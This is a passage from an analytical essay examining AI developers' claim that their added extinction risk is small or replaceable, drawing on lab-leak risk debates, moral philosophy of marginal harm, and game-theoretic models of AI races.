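| Estimate | Event | One laboratory, one year | Ten laboratories, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klotz and Sylvester, from American records | Escape | 0.2% | 18% |
| Klotz and Sylvester, worst case | Escape | 2.4% | 91% |
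| Lipsitch and Inglesby | Pandemic | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1% to 10% |
| Fouchier | Infection of a worker | Below 1 in 1 million | Below 1 in 10,000 |
| Fouchier | Infection that spreads further | Below 1 in 33 billion | Below 1 in 330 million |

The ten-year figures in the last three rows apply the formula for independent sources to each author's yearly estimate.

Multiplying these reductions together assumes that each precaution still works when the others have failed. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, pointed out that one mistake can bypass them all. In three recent incidents, staff of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had sent dangerous material out of secure laboratories because they believed it was harmless. The people who received it wouldn't have had Fouchier's cabinets, vaccines or quarantine. Lipsitch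 and Inglesby also called his factor of ten arbitrary and thought he had counted some protections twice, because many workers in the original records were already vaccinated.

An estimate as low as 1 in 33 billion is also very sensitive to errors in the reasoning behind it. If there is even a 1 in 1,000 chance that Fouchier made a serious mistake and the true risk is the lowest of Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, the risk of a pandemic is at least 1 in 10 million a year, more than 3,000 times his estimate. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk limits may encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates, and a scientist who wants permission to continue faces the same temptation. Fouchier's critics also had commitments. Klotz worked for an arms control organisation and had been warning about this research for years.

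Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, accepted for the sake of argument Fouchier's one-in-a-million chance of an infection per laboratory per year. Over ten years, 30 laboratories would then have a 0.03% chance of at least one infection. Assuming a 10% chance that an infection would lead to a pandemic, and 140 million deaths if it did, he calculated 4,200 expected deaths, or 14 per laboratory per year. He remarked that no ethics board would approve a study expected to kill 14 people a year.

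Fouchier answered in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"* (2015) that "just over a handful" of laboratories had done such work, and that Klotz had ignored his much lower figure for onward spread. He conceded that his factor of ten was an assumption that needed further analysis. *The pandemic risk of an accidental lab leak of enhanced flu virus* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2020) later counted 14 institutions working with bird flu viruses that scientists had made transmissible.

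The main disagreement was about the chance of a pandemic, not the number of laboratories. Replacing 30 laboratories with six would reduce Klotz's total by a factor of five, but replacing his 10% chance of a pandemic with the top of Fouchier's range for onward spread would reduce it by a factor of more than 3,000, to about one expected death. Adding up contributions correctly is of limited use when experts disagree this much about a single one. A later official assessment narrowed the range somewhat. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, the consultancy Gryphon Scientific put the chance of an accidental pandemic from all such research in the United States at 0.002% to 0.1% a year. Its upper figure equals Lipsitch and Inglesby's upper figure for just one laboratory, so its estimate was lower than theirs. But its lowest figure is still hundreds of thousands of times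 higher than Fouchier's for his own laboratory.

Fouchier also made a version of the small-share argument. He wrote that natural flu pandemics had occurred about every 30 years, so the next one was far more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory. That is certainly true on his own figures. On Lipsitch and Inglesby's highest figure, ten laboratories would add about 1 percentage point to a natural risk of about 3.3% a year, a relative increase of 30%. In either case, the laboratory risk is added to the natural risk, and the size of the natural risk does not reduce it.

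Williams and colleagues note that people in biosecurity sometimes reason that one more laboratory adds relatively little risk if several already work with the same virus. This may be true of the risk that someone learns how to make the virus, since the knowledge already exists, but it is wrong for accidents. If each laboratory has an independent 0.2% yearly chance of an escape, the second raises the chance of at least one escape by 0.1996 percentage points, almost as much as the first.

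### Krueger's objection and the replies

In *Marginal risk is BS*, the AI researcher David Krueger uses a similar comparison to attack the whole idea of marginal risk. He imagines a virus laboratory so badly secured that it has a 1% chance of causing a pandemic every month. The laboratory then learns that another is just as careless. Krueger says this obviously doesn't make the first laboratory's conduct acceptable. It also barely changes the arithmetic, since the first laboratory still adds 0.99 percentage points of risk a month.

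Krueger also argues that there are only three to ten frontier developers, so one developer's marginal risk should be a tenth to a third of the total. If the total risk of extinction were 10%, that would be 1 to 3.3 percentage points. He doubts that dividing an unacceptable risk by three or even ten makes it acceptable. He adds that developers can always reduce the marginal risk of a step by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace.

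One reader replied that Krueger had missed the real argument, because people who work on advanced AI think they improve the odds of a good future, not that they add only a little risk. This reply assumes that the winner decides the outcome, or that a careful company improves its rivals' behaviour, whereas Krueger had treated developers as independent sources of risk. Krueger answered that he was criticizing the concept's growing place in institutions, not anyone's personal reasons. The reader is right about Amodei's main argument, but companies have also used the argument Krueger criticized. Anthropic's old clause and OpenAI's current one both rest on the claim that an increase in risk would be small or not meaningful.

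Another commenter challenged his arithmetic. Suppose that each of three developers has an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and a 10% chance of making it safe. The first to build one decides the outcome, because a safe system would prevent dangerous ones later. The chance that at least one developer builds one is 99.2% (1 − 0.2³), and the chance of catastrophe is 0.9 times that, or 89.28%. With two developers, it is 86.4%. The third therefore adds 2.88 percentage points, far less than a third of the total.

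The calculation is correct. Krueger accepted that his own had been too simple, but replied that it works better when the risks are smaller. If three independent developers each pose a 1% risk, any one of them adds 33% of the total. At 10% each, that share is 30%, and at 50% it is 14%. Krueger's rule of thumb therefore works for moderate risks that don't share a cause, but fails when disaster is nearly certain or when developers are likely to fail together.

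But the commenter's example doesn't excuse the developers. A single developer would already create a 72% risk, and the third adds little only because the first two have already made catastrophe so likely. The commenter called the scenario terrible and agreed that such a calculation leaves out the possibility of coordination. If all three stopped together, they would remove the entire 89 percentage points of risk, although their marginal contributions add up to less than nine.

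### What a company would have to show

A claim about marginal risk needs different evidence depending on which argument it supports. Rivals may also respond to a company's choice, which the formulas above leave out. A company that says its own addition is small needs to know:

- which danger it means, since the same model can be a substitute for others in misuse and a separate source of risk in loss of control
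- what would happen if it held back, including what its rivals would then do
- its own chance of causing the harm, in percentage points and over a stated period, counting every model and decision in that period
- how likely the other developers are to cause the same harm, and how far their failures would share a cause with its own

If it says that a rival's model makes its safeguards pointless, it also needs to show that:

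- the rival's model is at least as capable and really does have weaker protection
- the two models are perfect substitutes for attackers
- the harm doesn't grow with the number of people who use unprotected models

And if it says that the world is safer with it in the race, it needs estimates of:

- its own risk, compared with that of the particular rivals whose place it would take
- its chance of winning
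- how much its presence speeds everyone up, and what the lost time does to their safety
- whether a winner with a safe system could stop others from building a dangerous one later

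## Whether a small or replaceable contribution is an excuse

A company that could supply all these figures might correctly report that its next model would raise the risk of extinction from 10% to 10.5%, but it would still need a reason to think the increase acceptable. Since the 1970s, philosophers have argued about whether people may do harm that is very slight, or that others would do anyway. AI companies use the same excuses that these philosophers examine, mostly through imaginary cases about bandits, torturers and people buying chicken.

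In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) describes several "mistakes in moral mathematics", one of which is to measure what a person does by their share of what the group achieves. In his example, rising water has trapped a hundred miners, and the weight of four people on a platform would raise the lift and save them. Four rescuers are already going. A fifth can join them, or go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. The fifth should save the ten, because the miners will be saved either way. Counting shares favors the mine, since each of five rescuers there would be credited with twenty lives, but the ten others would then die needlessly.

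Counting shares can also make a contribution look too small. Suppose it takes all four rescuers to lift a hundred trapped miners to safety, and one of them could save fifty people elsewhere. That rescuer's share is only twenty-five lives, so counting shares favors leaving, even though the hundred miners would then die.

Parfit concludes that people should compare what would happen if they acted with what would happen if they didn't. When the effects are known, then, a small share of the total risk is no excuse. The company in the example would account for just under 5% of the total risk, but that percentage doesn't affect whether the benefits of its model are worth 41 million expected deaths. Accepting this doesn't require consequentialism, the view that only an act's consequences make it right or wrong, because nearly every moral theory gives some weight to how many people an act harms.

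### Harms too small to notice

Jonathan Glover (1975) distinguished the claim that an act makes no difference from the claim that it makes only an insignificant one. *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of Pomona College course notes on his essay, explains that he thought people who make the second claim often suffer from a "size illusion". For example, donors conclude that a donation does nothing significant for anyone because it won't end a famine, although it may save somebody's life. A company suffers from the same illusion if it looks only at how close a 10.5% risk of catastrophe is to a 10% risk.

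In Glover's best-known example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a plate of a hundred baked beans for lunch. On the first raid, each bandit eats one villager's lunch. On the next, each takes one bean from every plate. The villagers go just as hungry as before, but because nobody can notice the loss of a single bean, the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm" (quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting*, 2013).

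Glover holds that each bandit does a fraction of the total harm, not zero. The bandits take 10,000 beans between them, so each is responsible for a hundred, or one lunch. Parfit rejects dividing the total into shares, but here that method gives the same answer as counting the difference each bandit makes, because every bean a bandit takes is a bean some villager loses. The two methods give different answers for the miners, where the fifth rescuer has a share in the rescue but makes no difference to it.

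Parfit replaces the beans with pain, which makes the problem harder. A thousand torturers once had one victim each, and each torturer turned a switch a thousand times, causing severe pain in steps too small to feel. Now each torturer presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

One explanation of why the torturers act wrongly is that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, and a thousand such increases add up. Parfit believes this, but many people don't. He therefore prefers to say that each torturer acts wrongly by joining a group that together causes great suffering. Now suppose only one torturer comes to work, and the victims are already in pain from natural causes. This torturer's button does what it did before, but nobody else is contributing. Parfit is inclined to think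 that pressing it is still wrong, but he knows that many people disagree.

Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, raised the same question about the explosion at Chernobyl and the toxic leak at Bhopal, which killed people and allegedly did slight and imperceptible harm to many others. The excuse that a harm is imperceptible is weaker for AI companies, because everyone dies if their half a percentage point of risk makes the difference. Parfit thought it plausible to say that an imperceptible benefit is no benefit, but not plausible to say that "a very small chance is not a chance".

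### A small chance of crossing a threshold

Many harms occur only when enough people contribute, so most contributions seem to do nothing. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues that this is no excuse for someone who doesn't know where the threshold is. He imagines a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25 and sends for another crate each time 25 have sold. A customer who buys one chicken has a 1 in 25 chance of causing the farm to raise 25 more. The expected effect is 1/25 × 25, or one chicken, the same as if the butcher replaced each chicken individually.

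Kagan adds that the buyer's place in the queue doesn't matter. If the butcher sells 67 chickens in a day, he orders two crates, and he would still have ordered two if any one customer had stayed away. A purchase makes a difference only when the day's total is an exact multiple of 25. A customer with no information about the total has a 1 in 25 chance of making a difference.

The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose 20 developers each release one unsafe model, and enough unsafe models would overwhelm the world's defences and cause a disaster that kills 10 million people. Nobody knows how many it would take, but every number from 1 to 20 is equally likely. One developer that holds back prevents the disaster only if it would take exactly 20 models, which has a 1 in 20 chance. Holding back therefore saves 500,000 lives in expectation, although it will probably save nobody.

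Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, objects that people often know more than Kagan assumes. His example is Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of every month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and lets a neighbour burn the rest. If Richard sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. By Kagan's reasoning, a buyer might estimate a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing Richard to print 5,000 more shirts. But anyone who knows Richard's sales figures knows the chance is far lower. If it were 1 in 10 million, the expected effect of a purchase would be 0.0005 shirts instead of one.

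Budolfson thinks real supply chains work in a similar way. Shops throw away some meat, and ranchers respond to bad markets by feeding their cattle less, so these buffers absorb one customer's choice long before it can affect how many animals ranchers breed. Even small buffers can do this if they are reliable. When they are, the expected effect of one purchase is much closer to zero than to the average effect per purchase.

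Alastair Norcross, who had made an argument like Kagan's, replied that such attacks fail even against the specific calculations he and Kagan had offered. In *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), Richard Yetter Chappell instead asks how many people would have to change their behaviour to breach the buffer. If that is more people than could ever be persuaded, the whole group would achieve nothing either, and there's no conflict between what one person should do and what everyone should do.

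Budolfson is right that the chance of crossing a threshold depends on the evidence, and that dividing the total harm by the number of people can badly overstate the harm to expect from one person's contribution. But his objection helps AI companies less than it helps shoppers. Richard's customers have years of sales figures, whereas Anthropic has often been unable to tell whether its own models had crossed a dangerous threshold. There are also only a handful of frontier developers, with no long chain of wholesalers to absorb the effects of what each one does. Buffers can change how much risk a company adds, but not how bad it is to add a given amount. Once a company has conceded that it adds half a percentage point, that figure already accounts for any buffers.

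Evidence about thresholds could show that things are worse than developers think. If the developers in the example learned that the threshold for disaster was between five and ten unsafe models, none of the twenty could prevent it by holding back alone. Each developer's marginal risk would be zero, even though together they would be certain to kill 10 million people.

### Helping without making a difference

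Kagan denies that a case like Parfit's torturers is possible. If the victim were asked "Are you in pain?" after each turn of the switch, the answer would be no at the start and yes at the end, so it must change after some single turn. That turn makes a difference the victim can report. If Kagan is right, every such case involves a threshold, and each torturer has some chance of crossing it.

Julia Nefsky rejects that argument and also thinks calculations of expected benefit may give people too weak a reason to act. She uses another example of Parfit's, in which 10,000 people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart for 10,000 thirsty men in the desert. One pint gives each man an extra drop. Even if that drop has a chance of making someone's thirst slightly less painful, the donor's wish to keep the water might outweigh the expected benefit.

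Her alternative is that an act can help even if it makes no difference, an idea that Nefsky (2016) summarises in *Featured Philosop-her*. Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, sets out the two conditions:

- it is possible that the outcome will fail to occur at least partly because too few people act
- it is possible that the outcome will occur at least partly because enough people act.

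If both are true, each act can make progress towards the outcome. If the outcome is already settled, a further act is superfluous. In Asker's example, passengers bail out a leaking ship, unaware that infallible pumps will start just in time to save it. Their bailing may be part of what keeps the ship afloat, but it doesn't help in Nefsky's sense, because the ship was never going to sink.

On this account, a developer that holds back helps to prevent a catastrophe as long as it is uncertain whether enough others will do the same. The replacement argument removes this reason to hold back only if rivals are certain to go ahead whatever happens. Few leaders claim to know that they will. Vice President Vance, for example, said only that China might not pause.

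The weakness of Nefsky's account is that its conditions concern only what is possible. A pause would meet both conditions whether its chance of contributing to an agreement was even or one in a billion. Asker argues that, by Nefsky's own standards, the account fails to supply a sufficiently weighty reason in all the cases it should cover. A company weighing a pause against the loss of its lead needs to know how much the pause is likely to help, so it has to return to something like expected value.

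### A job that someone else would take

The classic example of the replacement argument is George, a character the philosopher Bernard Williams invented in *Against Utilitarianism*. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health, has small children and can't find work. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare, which George opposes. The older man points out that the research will continue whatever George does, and that if he refuses, the job will go to someone without scruples who will pursue the work with more zeal.

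A consequentialist who accepts these facts applies the net-benefit argument to George's choice and concludes that he should take the job. Suppose the research has a 6% chance of leading to a mass killing if the keen chemist does it, and a 5% chance if George does. George's work would be dangerous, but taking the job would lower the risk by one percentage point and feed his family.

The conclusion holds only if the example leaves out no relevant facts. If George takes the job, the keen chemist will presumably look for another and may find one in a different weapons laboratory, so that two people do the research instead of one. George may also be better at the research than he expects. The comparison with AI companies is imperfect too, because George would fill an existing vacancy, whereas Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a new company. OpenAI stayed in business, so the field gained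 another developer.

Glover accepted the consequentialist view that an act which truly makes no difference isn't wrong, but he doubted that this is true as often as people say. One person's withdrawal can lead others to withdraw, as when a political party loses some supporters and others then see less point in voting for it. He also thought it would be dangerous for everyone to accept "it makes no difference" as an excuse, because people would persuade themselves that it applied to their own terrible conduct. He therefore discussed whether those who accept the excuse should keep it to themselves. An AI company can't do that once it has put the excuse in a published policy, where any rival can adopt it.

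Consequentialists hold that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent others from doing as for what they do themselves, a doctrine that Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2019) calls negative responsibility. George would therefore have to give up his opposition to these weapons whenever other people's plans meant that doing so would lead to a better outcome. Bernard Williams objected that this would separate George from the commitments around which he had built his life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* describes much of his work as an attempt to show how moral theory can avoid alienating people in this way.

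Williams didn't think integrity always outweighs the consequences. In another of his examples, a captain will kill twenty villagers unless a traveller called Jim shoots one of them, in which case the other nineteen will be spared. Williams suspected that the consequentialists were right about Jim. Someone who refuses to take part in a harm may also be keeping their own conscience clear at the expense of the victims, who would surely prefer that George took the job instead of the keen chemist.

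The argument from integrity fits employees better than companies. A company has no life to build around a commitment, although the people who run it do. The argument explains why an engineer might reasonably resign from a frontier developer even if someone else would fill the job within a week. It doesn't show that everyone should resign, because another engineer's deepest commitment might be to making the technology safe from the inside.

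Defenders of group responsibility reject the replacement argument for a different reason. In Parfit's simplest case, two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have been fatal. Neither shooter makes a difference given what the other does, so judging each act by its own effects absurdly implies that nobody did wrong. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. To exclude bystanders, he limits the group to the smallest number of people who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

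Under this principle, the two companies whose interchangeable models together triple the yearly chance of a biological attack both act wrongly, even though each has a marginal risk of zero. George's case is less clear because the other chemist hasn't done anything and may never act. The AI race is usually closer to the case of the two shooters than to George's, since the rivals that companies cite are already building AI.

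But if only one shooter refrains, nobody is saved, so blaming both doesn't settle what either should do. Parfit says that people who have done the best they can alone should also ask whether they belong to a group that could do better, and persuade the group to act if they can. A developer that believes it is replaceable therefore has a stronger duty to seek an agreement than one that could lower the risk by itself.

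People can talk about an agreement without contributing to it. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, criticises the idea that people should add their water to the cart just to take part in a shared effort. If taking part means expressing concern, they could do that by holding up a supportive banner and keeping their water. A chief executive who endorses an industry-wide slowdown while training the next model at full speed is doing much the same, unless the endorsement makes the slowdown more likely.

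### When rivals reason alike

The replacement argument assumes that rivals' decisions are fixed, but a leader who finds it convincing has some reason to expect that rivals will too. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter explored this idea in a 1983 *Scientific American* column. He invited twenty friends to choose once, without consulting one another, whether to cooperate or defect in a game for money. Each would receive $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected. But any player would earn more by defecting, whatever the others chose.

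Hofstadter argued that perfectly rational players would all reach the same answer, so each was in effect choosing between everyone cooperating and everyone defecting. He called this reasoning superrationality and thought it required them to cooperate. Only six of the twenty players did, and they earned $15 each, while the fourteen defectors earned $43 each.

Suppose two developers would each independently pose a 10% risk of catastrophe by proceeding. The first thinks the second is 80% likely to proceed if the first does, but only 40% likely if the first holds back, purely because they think alike. If the first treats its own decision as evidence of what the second will do, it expects a total risk of 17.2% if it proceeds and 4% if it holds back, a difference of 13.2 percentage points. A causal decision theorist, who counts only what a choice brings about, would reply that holding back doesn't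 make the second developer any less likely to proceed. On that view, the first developer adds between 9.2 and 9.6 points by proceeding, depending on how likely the second is to proceed.

Philosophers haven't settled which view is right, and Hofstadter's friends, though intelligent, reasoned very differently about the same problem. A causal decision theorist can still count any real influence a pause has, such as prompting a rival who sees it to pause too.

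### Probabilities small enough to ignore

A company might say that the risk it adds is so improbable that a sensible person would ignore it. Some philosophers do think we should ignore sufficiently small probabilities. Otherwise, a stranger could talk someone into handing over their wallet by promising an enormous reward, because a large enough reward would make this worthwhile in expectation, however unlikely the stranger was to keep the promise.

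In 1777, the French naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring probabilities below 1 in 10,000. He reasoned that a 56-year-old man has about that chance of dying within the next day and doesn't worry about it. Bradley Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), lets people choose their own limits within reason and sets his at about 1 in 2 quadrillion.

An increment of 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000, is ten times Buffon's limit and 2 trillion times Monton's. An increment of 5 percentage points is 500 times Buffon's. A company that admits to adding a risk in this range can't ignore it under either proposal. Compton's reported limit for the risk of igniting the atmosphere was well below Buffon's.

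Parfit thought it was a mistake to ignore very small chances when very many people are at risk or when the chance recurs very often. He imagined nuclear engineers who disregard any risk of one in a million. Suppose there are 100 reactors, each with 100 components, and each component has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day. The engineers would disregard the risk from every component, yet a catastrophe would be more likely than not within ten weeks.

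A developer could also get under Buffon's limit by taking the same risk in smaller steps, since a 1% monthly risk is only about 1 in 73,000 an hour. Lundgren and Stefánsson show in *Against the De Minimis Principle* (2020) that any rule for ignoring small risks has this problem. Suppose someone is certain to die in one of a million equally likely ways. Each way has a probability of one in a million, so a rule that ignores such probabilities ignores a certain death. Adding up the probabilities before applying the rule would avoid this, but they argue that ordinary people lack the information and mental capacity to do so.

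Yoaav Isaacs raises a related objection in *Probabilities Cannot Be Rationally Neglected* (2016). He argues that people who neglect small probabilities must be willing to accept an arbitrarily high risk for an arbitrarily small reward, unless they violate dominance, the principle that one shouldn't choose an option that turns out worse whatever happens. Suppose a wheel has 20,000 numbers, and someone offers a player a cent to accept death if it stops on 1, another cent for 2, and so on. Each offer adds a risk of 1 in 20,000, half of Buffon's limit. A player who judges each offer separately will accept them all and face certain death for $200.

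Defenders can reply that the player should judge the whole series at once. But Petra Kosonen shows in *Probability Discounting and Money Pumps* (2024) that people who treat small probabilities as zero violate standard principles of rational choice, and that a trader can exploit them through a series of exchanges that leaves them worse off. She discusses several ways to avoid this, but concludes that the problem makes this kind of discounting less plausible.

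In *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* (2023), Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it. If every operator ignores that chance, nobody fires, although together they would probably have succeeded. Any rule for discounting small probabilities must therefore account for what others in the same position could do. Regulators have practical reasons to ignore trivial risks, such as saving effort, but those reasons don't extend to half a percentage point of extinction risk.

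### Risks that people have not agreed to

Under all of these theories, the seriousness of a known harm doesn't depend on its share of the total. Adding 41 million expected deaths needs an equally large justification whether one reasons from consequences, group responsibility or the duties people owe each other. The theories differ about harm that someone else would certainly cause anyway. A consequentialist will excuse the person who causes it, a defender of integrity will let that person refuse, and a defender of group responsibility may still condemn everyone who takes part.

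Moral theories also differ over whether benefits are enough to justify imposing a risk. A consequentialist could approve of adding half a percentage point of extinction risk if the same model was likely to cure enough diseases. But a surgeon may not perform a dangerous operation on an unwilling patient just because the odds favour it, and none of the 8.2 billion people at risk from AI has consented. Half a percentage point is about two thirds of the average person's chance of dying in a given year. Someone with a terminal illness might gladly accept that risk in exchange for faster medical research, but a healthy parent of young children might not, and people who haven't been born can't be asked.

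Requiring everyone's consent would forbid too much, since drivers and airlines also endanger people who never agreed to it. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), Sven Ove Hansson proposes a less demanding test, under which exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Road traffic can pass because most people endangered by other drivers also benefit from roads and have some say over the rules. AI development might pass if its benefits were widely shared and the public could influence how much risk developers took, but at present a few companies largely decide that themselves.

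The replacement argument does little to meet this test. A company may be right that withdrawing would protect nobody because a rival would impose the same risk, but the people at risk haven't consented to either company's conduct. A careful company could make a better case by arguing that it is rescuing people from a more dangerous rival, much as a doctor may treat an unconscious patient without permission. But doctors can rely on that exception only while the patient is unable to answer, and since the public is able to, a company that claims to act on the public's behalf has reason to ask for its consent.

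## What models of an AI race predict

Economists and political scientists have built models in which a race can become dangerous even if every firm estimates the risk correctly. Each firm looks after its own interests, and together they create a total risk that all of them would rather avoid. In these models, each firm's choice depends on what it expects the others to do, whereas simpler calculations of marginal risk hold rivals' behaviour fixed.

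### One firm's calculation

Suppose two firms compete for a prize worth $1 trillion. If both race or both are cautious, each has a 50% chance of winning, but a firm that races against a cautious rival has an 80% chance. Each firm that races adds five percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone. Each firm's owners value their lives and whatever else they would lose at another $1 trillion. The table gives the expected payoffs in billions of dollars, with the first firm's payoff first.

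| | Second firm holds back | Second firm races |
|---|---|---|
| First firm holds back | 500 and 500 (no added risk) | 140 and 710 (5% risk) |
| First firm races | 710 and 140 (5% risk) | 350 and 350 (10% risk) |

A firm that races alone, for example, has a 76% chance of surviving and winning (0.95 × 0.8), which is worth $760 billion. The 5% chance of catastrophe costs its owners $50 billion, leaving $710 billion.

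Each firm gains $210 billion by racing, whatever the other does. But if both race, each expects $350 billion, compared with $500 billion if neither does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The firms' losses are tiny compared with everyone else's. Five percentage points of extinction risk means 410 million expected deaths. Valuing each life at $1 million, far less than American regulators do, puts the loss at $410 trillion, nearly 2,000 times the firm's gain. With these payoffs, racing stays profitable until each racer adds about 17 percentage points of risk.

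A model can even predict that a worse catastrophe would deter nobody from deploying. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a disaster harms all the players equally, so the harm appears in every player's payoff and cancels out when they decide when to deploy. This is close to a mathematical version of the replacement argument, in which a firm that expects to face the same disaster whoever deploys first considers only the prize.

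### Trading safety for speed

In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built an early model of how an AI race erodes safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

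The teams also feel some degree of enmity toward each other, measured from 0, where a team doesn't mind who succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

A team that cuts its safety slightly is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. It stops cutting when these effects balance. If nobody knows any team's skill, including their own, that happens at:

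safety = maximum skill ÷ (enmity × number of teams)

Safety can't exceed 1. If maximum skill and enmity are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses 0.2, and the risk is 80%. In each case, the choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows only its own skill, and when it knows every team's skill. The table applies their formulas with enmity set to 1. A higher maximum skill means that skill matters more relative to cutting corners.

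| Teams | Maximum skill | Risk if no skill is known | Risk if teams know their own | Risk if teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

This race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) later found that information about rivals has opposing effects. States compete less when they discover they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they discover they are close.

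In Armstrong and colleagues' model, one team's restraint reduces the danger. If one of the two teams at 50% risk raises its safety from 0.5 to 0.6 while the other changes nothing, the first team's chance of winning falls to about 40%, and the total risk falls to 46%. The first team's chance of building a successful AI falls only slightly, from 25% to 24.3%, but a purely selfish team would still refuse to make the change. If both teams made the change, the risk would fall to 40% and each would have a 30% chance of success.

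In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) models a race in which one firm's restraint may not reduce the risk. A catastrophe occurs if any player's technology exceeds an unknown threshold, so the risk depends only on the most reckless player's choice. If the others are fully reckless, a cautious player lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. Full recklessness by everyone is therefore always an equilibrium.

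More cautious equilibria may also exist, and in those a player that goes further than the rest creates all the extra risk. Polborn notes that if the players move one after another, only the best equilibrium survives. A cautious first move can therefore matter, provided rivals see it before they choose.

### When a leader holds back

A leader considering a pause also has to ask what the competitor behind it would do with the time. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states competing to use a powerful new technology, which one state may understand better than the other. In each period, a state can deploy the technology or wait and perhaps learn more. The most powerful version it can build gives it the best chance of winning, but also the highest chance of a disaster that harms both states. A state that waits long enough masters the technology and can use it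 safely.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the laggard's behaviour depends on how much it dreads losing and whether its inferior technology might still win. A fairly capable laggard that dreads losing gambles on safety immediately, because it has little hope of winning otherwise. If it catches up, it becomes more careful, since it can then achieve the same performance with less risk. A laggard that dreads losing less, or is too far behind to win by gambling, waits. The race becomes more dangerous if this kind of laggard catches up, because it then has technology worth deploying.

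A leader's pause gives both states time to learn. If the laggard would otherwise wait, a pause makes the leader more likely to master the technology before a disaster, but also gives the laggard a chance to become a serious competitor. Against a hostile, capable laggard, a pause helps only if the laggard catches up before its gamble causes a disaster. The leader may even deploy early to end the race before that happens. Lower enmity never raises the risk in this model, so a leader that wants to pause has good reason to improve relations with the laggard first.

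Safety research can also backfire. In one numerical example with low enmity, both states always deploy the most powerful version of their AI if its chance of causing disaster is below about 17%, but they can hold back if the chance is above about 20%. Research that cut the chance from 21% to 16% could therefore raise the overall risk by making recklessness more attractive. But past a certain point, further improvements do make the race safer, and the states reach that point sooner when enmity is high.

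### Racing at a loss

Firms may race for a technology that they would be better off without. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. The firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed and the risk of "doom" rises. Above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

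Dziuda explained that firms stay in the race because a catastrophe would affect them whether or not they took part, so each firm "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins" (UChicago Harris, 2026). UChicago Harris, which published the article, is the policy school where two of the three economists work.

As a simplified example, suppose again that the prize is worth $1 trillion, that a catastrophe would cost each firm's owners $1 trillion, and that the risk is 20% however many firms take part. With two equally matched firms, each expects to gain $200 billion. With four, each expects to break even. With five, each expects to lose $40 billion, because an 80% chance of surviving times a one-in-five chance of the prize is worth $160 billion, while the expected loss from a catastrophe is $200 billion. But a firm that withdrew while the other four continued would expect to lose the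 full $200 billion.

Leaving would benefit a firm only if it reduced the risk from 20% to below 4%. A firm that cared only about its own payoff would therefore stay even if it knew that leaving would halve the risk and save 820 million lives in expectation. If all five firms stopped, none would lose anything.

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, if a company can convincingly bind itself to a slower, safer course, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. An announcement that the company could reverse next month would not have the same effect. In the model, rules that bind everyone also relieve the pressure on each firm to sacrifice safety, which may explain why some executives call for regulation while investing billions in the race.

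Limiting firms' resources is less reliable. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but that the effect on risk reverses at the critical number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms spend some of the money on safety.

### How much one lab could achieve

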